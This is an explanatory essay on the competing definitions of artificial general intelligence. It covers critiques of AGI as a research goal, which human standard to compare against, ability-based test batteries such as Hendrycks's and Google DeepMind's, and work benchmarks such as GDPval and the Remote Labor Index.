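AGI's first supporters expected machines to go beyond the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", but they had a separate term for machines beyond that level. In September 2026 Musser found that many people had merged the two ideas. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that people who say "AGI" now often mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

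Agüera y Arcas thinks this confuses how general a system is with how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general because people could ask them for almost anything, even though they were barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay. Anyone who requires AGI to match people would disagree, because the early models did many tasks badly.

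The drift is partly justified, though. Gubrud's definition already allowed for machines that surpass people, and the Charter's word "outperform" requires them to. A literal "every task" standard also comes close to requiring superintelligence, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others.

### Six objections to AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should not organise itself around AGI at all. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, that they say talk of AGI makes worse. If everyone who used the term had to define it completely, with tasks, human standard and limits, the objections to loose talk would disappear, and only the remaining objections, which concern the goal, would count against the concept itself.

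The trap that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the illusion of consensus would mostly disappear. People who share a word tend to assume that they share an aim, so a follower of DeepMind's definition and a follower of OpenAI's might agree that AGI is five years away while thinking of different machines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to contested concepts as such. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness, for example, have learned that it has several incompatible definitions, and they now argue openly about which to use.

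A complete definition would also help with the problem of "supercharging bad science", in which vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of a paper that treated a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". If the tasks were written down, a reader could at least ask which of them required imagination. But some of the problem would remain, because researchers in every branch of machine learning are tempted to present a result they stumbled on as the one they were testing for.

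"Generality debt" means using a tool's flexibility as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, such as the maximum load of a lift. A system that is supposed to work in any environment has no such conditions, so nobody can say when the testing is finished. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list eight things that "generality" can mean, from the variety of tasks to whether the results surprise people. A written task set would remove much of the generality debt, but it would require admitting that the system is not for everything.

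The other three traps would remain. One of them, "presuming value-neutrality", is the mistake of treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. The example is "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Defining intelligence, like defining health, requires deciding which abilities are good to have, even if the definition looks neutral because it is a formula.

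*Unsocial Intelligence* traces such choices through many definitions of AGI. OpenAI's wording ranks work by its economic value. Suleyman's test for what he calls "artificial capable intelligence" does so even more plainly, since it requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Definitions also differ on whether physical tasks count. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should go into an average American home and make coffee, whereas a Google DeepMind framework from 2023, *Levels of AGI*, excludes physical tasks. A third difference is whether a system has to think in a human-like way or only get the results.

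*Unsocial Intelligence* also warns against borrowing from the science of human intelligence, because the *g* factor is disputed. The factor summarises results on a set of tests, but those results do not show that a single underlying ability causes them. Critics have complained for a century that the reasoning is circular. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is "what the tests test". Goertzel counted the link with *g* as one of the strengths of the term "AGI", which leaves the term open to the same dispute.

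Specifying the definition fully would make these choices visible but not neutral. That is a good reason to argue for them openly, but it is not an objection to AGI in particular, since every goal for a technology reflects some view of what is worth having. Some of the choices also have reasons that are not political. *Unsocial Intelligence* itself gives one in a footnote for leaving human-like processes out of the definition: whether a machine needs them to match people is an open question that a definition should not settle in advance.

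In the "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, became dominant partly because chips that suited it happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that money now plays a similar role when labs define AGI by economic value. They may well be right, but incentives have also pushed the other way. McCarthy complained about the demand for applications at a time when it was drawing researchers away from general intelligence. If commercial incentives moved the field into narrow AI and later back out, we can't use them to judge which goal was better.

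The last trap, "normalised exclusion", means leaving most of the people AI affects out of decisions about it. The best-known example of the resulting harm is image-recognition systems that label Black people as gorillas, an error that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write was still happening more than eight years after the first reports. These systems were narrow, so the example is better evidence of exclusion in AI generally than of the claim that AGI makes it worse. That claim is still plausible, because plans to automate nearly all work affect nearly everyone, and very few of those people have had a say in them.

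Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also show that the other traps exist and give reasons to think that AGI makes them worse. They do not compare AGI projects with similar projects that have other goals, so it is hard to know how much the term contributes to these problems.

### AGI as a sales pitch

Other critics focus more on the role of money than on research. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term "AGI" because nobody can measure it, while others think companies like the term for the same reason. A company can easily claim great progress towards AGI if nobody knows what would count as reaching it.

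The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make this charge most fully in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say the term helps technology companies attract private and public money and avoid accountability for how they spend it. They quote the investor Masayoshi Son, who promised a "golden age" at the White House launch of a giant data-centre project, and Mark Zuckerberg, who said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of what his company was trying to build.

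The sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves calls this pattern "deep hype" in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Deep hype lasts much longer than ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, because it depends on stories about a technology that does not exist yet. These stories make the technology seem desirable and urgent, and he argues that they also make regulation look obsolete. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that frightening stories can have the same effect as hopeful ones. OpenAI said in its first announcement that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage it.

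There is good evidence that companies use the term loosely. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. A published list of tasks and a pass mark would have let other people check these claims, though it would not have prevented them.

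However, the charge is a weak objection to the concept, because whether a machine could match people at every cognitive task does not depend on who profits from saying so. Gubrud had nothing to sell when he defined AGI, and he was trying to prevent an arms race. Goertzel and his friends held on to the idea in the 1990s, when it hurt their reputations. A company can also exaggerate how close it is to a goal even when the goal is perfectly clear.

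### Is a vague goal still worth having?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the reply that the field should keep AGI as its goal and define it better. They accept that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps. It separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and it grades systems by level, as engineers grade self-driving cars. They also concede that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the other traps.

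They still want the field to drop the goal, for three reasons. The first is that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single unifying aim, while science does better with many specific ones. The second is that "intelligence" and "generality" carry so much cultural meaning that careful definitions will not stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto them. The third is that the aim of technology should be to benefit people, and researchers who pursue AGI tend to forget this.

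The first reason is the best of the three because it would apply even if AGI were perfectly defined. Researchers who want to predict floods or detect cancer don't need a view about AGI, and they lose out if most of the computing power goes to those who do. This is a reason not to make AGI the whole field's goal, but some laboratories could still pursue it. The second reason is about the word "AGI" and would be a reason to replace it. The third is true but doesn't help much in choosing projects, because "benefit people" is at least as vague as "AGI", and nearly everyone at OpenAI would say that it is their goal too.

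Another defence of AGI as a goal accepts that the goal is vague. Adams and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle to AGI was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results, and there were nearly as many designs as researchers. They began work on a roadmap at a workshop in 2009 but soon found that they agreed on neither a starting point nor a destination. They settled for a rough map of human development from infancy to adulthood, with tests along it as milestones. A group could then tell whether it was making progress without knowing exactly what the end result would look like.

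It is hard to say how much the shared goal helped. DeepMind and OpenAI both pursued it, and systems far more general than Watson now exist. But as Musser notes, large language models are trained on a specific task, predicting the next word in a passage. People can work on that without believing in AGI. Still, OpenAI might not have spent so much on scaling up a word predictor if it had only wanted better text prediction.

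Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that AGI was once a useful goal but no longer is. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI was so far from all of them that the differences hardly mattered, and the term was enough to give people a direction. Current systems have some of the abilities in the cloud and lack others, so the question of whether they have reached AGI no longer has one answer, and a useful goal would have to be more specific.

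*AGI is not a milestone*, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, goes further. They suggest that if AGI were such a momentous threshold, it would be obvious when somebody had crossed it. They expect no sudden change in what AI systems can do or in their effects on the world, and conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act. One exception is a party to a contract that mentions AGI, as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI did. This is a good argument against treating AGI as a finishing line, but it doesn't answer Toner's point about direction, since people can head towards Glasgow even though the city has no sharp edge.

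Toner suggests "superintelligence" as the term for a distant direction, which is just as fuzzy as "AGI" but still far enough away to be useful. A LessWrong post discussing her essay, *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, replies that in some domains it is not far away at all. The word may not stay useful for long. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to federal agencies and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

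## Which humans set the standard?

Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", and OpenAI's Charter requires systems that "outperform humans". Neither definition specifies which humans, and the choice can decide whether a system qualifies. In an example with invented scores, researchers test an AI system and three groups of people on the same four tasks.

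| Task | AI system | Typical adults | Median practitioners | Best experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | 85 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Planning a trip | 72 | 70 | 75 | 90 |
| Diagnosis from a doctor's notes | 75 | 10 | 70 | 92 |
| Proving theorems | 40 | 2 | 60 | 98 |

The system beats typical adults at all four tasks. It beats the median practitioner only at summarising and diagnosis, and it doesn't beat the best experts at any of the four. If these were the only cognitive tasks, the system would be AGI by the standard of typical adults but far from it by the standard of experts.

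Most of the gap between typical adults and practitioners comes from the specialist tasks. Typical adults score 10 at diagnosis and 2 at proving theorems because few of them have learned to do either, so a system can match them with a very low score. Nearly everyone has planned a trip, and practitioners score only five points higher on that task.

### Typical and well-educated adults

The lowest standard in common use comes from Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he says a system counts as "minimal AGI" if it can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues that a lower standard would include systems that fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher one would exclude many people, even though we think people have general intelligence.

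The word "typically" limits which tasks count, as well as which people. Most people can't prove theorems or diagnose patients, so neither task would count. The system in the example would still pass just by summarising and planning trips.

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first have to match typical human scores on every task in a large collection. A team with access to its inner workings would then spend a month or more looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. In December 2025 he said that AI systems were still unreliable at judging, for example, which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is further away. Because the abilities of AI systems are so uneven, this standard is harder to meet than the word "minimal" suggests.

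Legg had earlier written that AGI meant "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what the two men had publicly discussed the year before. But *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, had already credited him with nearly the same wording, including the reference to typical people.

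Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard a little higher, at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measure it with their ten areas of ability. A well-educated adult probably writes a better summary than a typical adult but is not much better at diagnosis. This standard also changes with schooling. The psychologist Gary Lupyan points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that teenagers today can pass calculus, which was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago.

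### Skilled professionals and *Levels of AGI*

*Levels of AGI* introduced the practice of setting the standard as a percentile of skilled people. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions, from the Turing test to the claim that chatbots are already AGI, and drew six principles from them:

- judge what a system can do, not how it does it
- require both generality and performance
- include cognitive and "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones
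- count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it
- test it on tasks that people value in real life
- describe stages on the way to AGI, not a single endpoint

"Levels of AGI" sorts AI systems in a grid by performance, which has six levels, and breadth, which is either narrow or general. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples in the grid date from September 2023.

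| Level | Human standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none yet |
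| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | the chess program Stockfish | none yet |

A general system at level 5 is what Morris and colleagues call artificial superintelligence.

The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The median practitioners in the four-task example therefore correspond to the Competent level. For specialist tasks, the median practitioner is a much higher standard than the typical adult, but for tasks that nearly everyone can do, the two are about the same. This may be why Morris and colleagues matched Legg's definition to the Competent level. They matched OpenAI's to the Exceptional level.

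Using percentiles partly addresses Majumdar's complaint that "human" is not a definite standard, since researchers can measure the median of a known group. But someone still has to choose the group. For example, the median member of a chess club would win nearly every game against the median person who knows the rules. Morris and colleagues do not specify how skilled a "skilled adult" must be.

A writer can also easily slip from one group to another. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes "human-competitive" AI in the text as performing at the level of a typical professional, but in its table as performing at the level of an average human. In the four-task example, the standard for diagnosis is 70 for a typical professional and 10 for an average human.

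A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at a few others. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, so they rated them Emerging overall. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats breadth as all or nothing. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* proposes a five-step scale of generality instead.

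Autonomy has a separate scale, also with six levels, which describes how people and the system divide the work. Take a family planning a trip:

- Level 0, no AI: the family uses a paper map and a guidebook.
- Level 1, tool: they use a search engine to look up trains.
- Level 2, consultant: they ask a chatbot for an itinerary.
- Level 3, collaborator: they work out the plan with it as equals.
- Level 4, expert: the system leads the planning and the family comments.
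- Level 5, agent: the system plans and books the whole trip by itself.

Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but that people need not use them, so a system could be AGI and still act only when asked. They expected full autonomy to work well only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, partly because an unsupervised agent needs to know when to consult people.

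The paper does not include a test. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, whether some are compulsory, and whether the humans in the comparison may use AI tools. They are not quite consistent about the share, since their definition of a level refers to "most" tasks but they expect the requirement to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. The system in the example matches median practitioners on two of the four tasks, which meets neither standard. If theorem proving were excluded, it would match them on two of three, which is "most" but not "a very high percentage".

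Scientific American adds that the paper gives no way to establish the human scores needed to calculate a percentile. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, told the magazine that choosing the right tasks for comparing machines with people was still "an active area of research". Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), addresses the choice of tasks with a taxonomy of human cognition.

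### The best expert in each field

Some definitions compare the system with the best human at each task. The researcher Tom Davidson, quoted in New Savanna's *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022), defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task "as well as any human", for no more than a human would charge. Aguirre's "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts and can acquire new skills.

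The most detailed version is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, wanted a name for the point at which human cognitive labour becomes totally obsolete. The median practitioner is too low a standard for this, because employers would still have a reason to hire anyone better than the median. His definition has three conditions:

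- the AI strictly dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, meaning those that people can do by remote work
- it does the tasks at least twice as fast
- its cost is within a factor of five of theirs

Greenblatt originally required the AI to be half the price of human workers. He changed this because AI that good would push wages down and the price of computing up until employers hardly cared which they used. The AI might then fail the cost condition because of its own effect on prices and wages.

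The human experts are also limited to using AI systems that were available by January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. Otherwise an expert could pass on the answers of the AI under test, and the researchers would be comparing the AI with itself.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely abandoned "AGI" and instead uses precise terms such as TED-AI in its models. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires a TED-AI to equal or beat the top experts at nearly every cognitive task. To make this measurable, the group imagines giving the system to a large technology company today, with three months to prepare. The system qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's computing power for AI.

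This measure is arguably easier to satisfy than the definition. Most remote workers are not the best in the world at their jobs, so a merely competent system could probably replace them. The best experts might also be among the 5% whose jobs the system need not automate. The difference could matter for forecasts such as *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. It describes TED-AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work.

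### Everything that any human has done

Legg uses "full AGI" to mean a system that can do everything human cognition makes possible, including extraordinary feats such as inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Typical people do not do these things, and he thinks builders could get a machine to the typical level without knowing how to take it further. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his forecast for "AGI" depends heavily on which one he means.

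Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves the term "AGI" for something close to full AGI. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of humans, "And I mean all." He does not think proving someone else's conjecture is enough. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system that plays Go at a world champion's level could have invented the game.

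Hassabis's best-known test concerns general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out the theory by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that if it could, "that would be AGI".

The test rules out memorising the answer, provided no later physics gets into the training data. But by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and predicted that gravity bends light, so the system would start with part of his solution. The test is also a poor measure of generality. Nearly every physicist of the time had the same information and did not find general relativity, so failing would not show that a system falls short of human experts in general. A system could pass without being able to do other tasks, such as planning a trip. Hassabis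 wants AGI to perform consistently across all cognitive tasks, so a system that rediscovered general relativity but made mistakes in simple arithmetic would pass his test without meeting his definition.

### Does the expert standard describe a person or a society?

Nobody is the best in the world at diagnosis, theorem proving and everything else. Aguirre describes full AGI as the intelligence that large collections of top experts would have if combined, and he acknowledges, "No human has this type of intelligence". One could object that this standard describes the ability of a whole society and has little to do with matching a human.

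Lower standards have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they also combine the abilities of different people. Very few people could match both the average doctor at medicine and the average mathematician at mathematics. Even the typical adult is a composite. If performance on ten tasks were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would reach the median on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true number would be higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one task.

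The main reply to the objection is that machines do not share the limits that force people to specialise. Someone who needed ten years to master each of fifty professions would take five centuries, and could not transfer that expertise directly to anyone else. Aguirre notes that people can copy an AI system along with its expertise, and can even merge what separate neural networks have learned. A developer could therefore train one system in all fifty professions and run as many copies as the hardware allowed. The expert standard is also the relevant one for a patient choosing between the system and the best doctor, since she doesn't need the doctor to be able to prove theorems.

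This is a good defence of the standard but not of the term "human-level". Aguirre himself treats full AGI as a synonym for "super-human general-purpose AI".

Matching the best individual at each task is not quite the same as matching a whole society, because people do many things only in groups. Teams of engineers routinely design modern computer chips, for example, but nobody could design one alone, so the best individual's score on that task is close to zero. A system could match every expert separately and still be unable to do what the experts can do together, unless its copies also worked well as a team.

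## Which tasks make up the human cognitive range?

Nobody can test a system on every cognitive task, so researchers need a list that is short enough to work through and broad enough for a pass to be evidence of general ability. Some list mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and assume that a system with all of them could do most of what people do. Others list work that professionals are paid to do and test systems on it.

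### How psychologists sorted mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their human standard. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory has three layers, with general ability at the top and broad abilities, such as visual processing, below it. Each broad ability divides into narrow ones, such as tracing a path through a maze.

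Psychologists found these groups by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the results of many tests. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, history, rotating shapes in the mind and imagining folded paper. Vocabulary and history scores have a correlation of 0.7, and so do rotating and folding scores. Every other pair has a correlation of 0.3. A simple model gives each person a general ability, *g*, plus a verbal ability and a spatial one:

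score = *a* × *g* + *b* × (verbal or spatial ability) + chance

If the three abilities are unrelated and everything except chance has a variance of 1, two tests that share only *g* have a correlation of *a*², and two that also share a broad ability have a correlation of *a*² + *b*². So *a*² is 0.3 and *b*² is 0.4, and the model reproduces all six correlations with three abilities.

Real analyses use far more tests, and the analyst has some freedom over how many abilities to extract. Carroll's 1993 book reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition and note that nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards it by the 2000s, though they also cite its critics. Even if the critics are wrong, the theory describes how people differ from one another, which is not quite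 the same as describing what a mind needs.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

The table gives an example of what each ability involves, with the scores of two OpenAI models.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Does a sandwich take longer to make than bread takes to bake? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
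| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Does a shopper know that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy? | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never fought | 4 | 4 |
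| Visual processing | Which flat shape folds into a cube? | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Do "tref" and "gref" rhyme? | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten points for each ability are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the one for adapting.

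Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks rather than set a fixed exam, and graders use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a system can do them. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders could reach different totals. The project's website lists scores for only two models, so there is no official figure for the much stronger systems of 2026. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

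### An average can hide a missing ability

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with the same zero but perfect scores on everything else would score 90% overall, even though it could not learn on the job. If it worked in a solicitor's office and a client asked on Monday for all her letters to go to her daughter's address, the system would send one to the old address on Tuesday and make the same mistake every week.

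Hendrycks and colleagues use this example themselves, calling the condition "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. That comparison fits the minimum score better than the average. A second system that scores 8 out of 10 on every ability averages 80%, below the amnesiac's 90%, but its lowest score is 80% rather than zero. The solicitor would be better off with the second system, though someone who only asks single questions might prefer the first.

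The two ways of scoring agree at 100%, since an average can reach 100% only if every ability does. Below 100%, the total depends on the weights. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%, and the amnesiac would fall from 90% to 70%, even though the abilities of both would be the same. A score of 57% therefore does not mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

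Requiring a system to pass on every ability avoids the problem of how to weight them, but it can be too strict. A system that drew circles too slowly would fail, however good it was at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree, so many well-educated adults would not get one. Requiring every ability to reach the level of a typical well-educated adult would be closer to their definition.

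It also matters whether a system may work around a weakness. For example, the solicitor could keep a file of instructions and give it to the system every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that giving a model ever longer notes is expensive and fails when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching the web cannot replace memory of private conversations.

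Failing a system for poor memory may be too harsh. People with poor memories keep diaries, and if the test covers the whole system, its notes are part of it. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model, released in November 2026, as working on ambiguous problems for days, so such workarounds may make up for more than they did in 2025. The fair test is whether the system gets the task right, for example by sending letters to the right address.

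### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has a different list. It includes eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing an impulse

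Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Both lists come from psychology, but they differ in what they treat as a separate ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics a tenth of the marks, whereas Google DeepMind does not list it as a separate faculty. Google DeepMind does include metacognition and social cognition, which are not among the ten abilities in the other list. It also measures speed separately, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Google DeepMind's paper calls its list a starting point, not the definitive account of cognition.

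Testing would have three stages. First, the system does a wide variety of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private so that no model can have learned the answers, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. Second, a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, researchers calculate what percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty.

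The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each cognitive faculty. A system at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 30th for social cognition would have a serious weakness, which the profile would show even if the system's average were high. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations.

This is a better design than a total out of 100, but it has not yet been put into practice, and the profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describe imaginary systems. The paper reports large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google launched a public competition to fill them when it announced the paper.

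### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists use short tests because the results help predict other abilities. Someone who can repeat eight digits backwards will probably also be good at following complicated instructions. A tape recorder can repeat a thousand digits but cannot follow any instructions. The digit test works for people because human minds are built alike, but a language model might resemble the tape recorder in some respects.

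Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, because it works from differences between people. Healthy adults hardly differ in their ability to tell which of two cars is bigger when one is further away, so this ability would contribute little to a theory based on correlations. But this kind of task has been difficult for AI systems, so a list of abilities based on human differences may leave out the ones that machines lack.

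Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial reply. They test many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They advise graders to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on similar ones, and they regard success on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. Their list also includes tasks nearly everyone can do, such as counting the people in a picture.

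*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to machines and that machines may have processes people lack. It therefore proposes measuring what a system can do rather than how it does it, using tasks in several formats so that a quirk of one format does not determine the result.

These precautions deal well with memorised answers and badly designed questions, but they do not show that a machine's score predicts what else it can do. To find out, researchers would have to compare scores with performance on real tasks. That comparison could also test the hypothesis in Google DeepMind's paper that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

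### GDPval and the work of professionals

Lists of paid work avoid this problem because AI can be tested on the tasks themselves. Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's Charter both measure AI against human work, but neither came with tasks that a model could attempt. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) supplied such tasks for OpenAI.

GDPval covers the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Within each, it selects the occupations that consist mostly of digital work and pay the most in total wages. There are 44 in all, including editors, social workers and estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and produced the human answers. Other professionals in the same field compare a model's work with the human's, without knowing which is which, and say whether one is better or the two are equally good.

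In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work. In updated results, the top model did at least as well as the expert in roughly 74% of comparisons. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

### The Remote Labor Index and complete projects

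The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects instead of single tasks. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects, across 23 fields, that took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

In one project, a client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. The AI system gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its output with the professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

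When the benchmark came out in the autumn of 2025, the best system managed 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% less than eight months later, when the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, compared with 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Judging the work is almost as hard as doing it. For a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening it in the right software. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. The automated judge still ranked the AI models well, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding whether one has reached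 the human standard.

Current models perform as unevenly on the projects as on the lists of abilities. They take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Across the index, they are no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI models with professionals on paid work. In autumn 2025 the best models were close to experts on GDPval but failed 97.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects involve more video, audio and 3D design than GDPval's tasks, and the judges want a finished product. Anyone who says that AI can or can't do "economically valuable work" therefore has to specify which work.

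### What "economically valuable work" leaves out

Both benchmarks test pieces of jobs. A social worker writes reports, but she also visits families, notices that a child has gone quiet, and remembers it at the next visit. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they say the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

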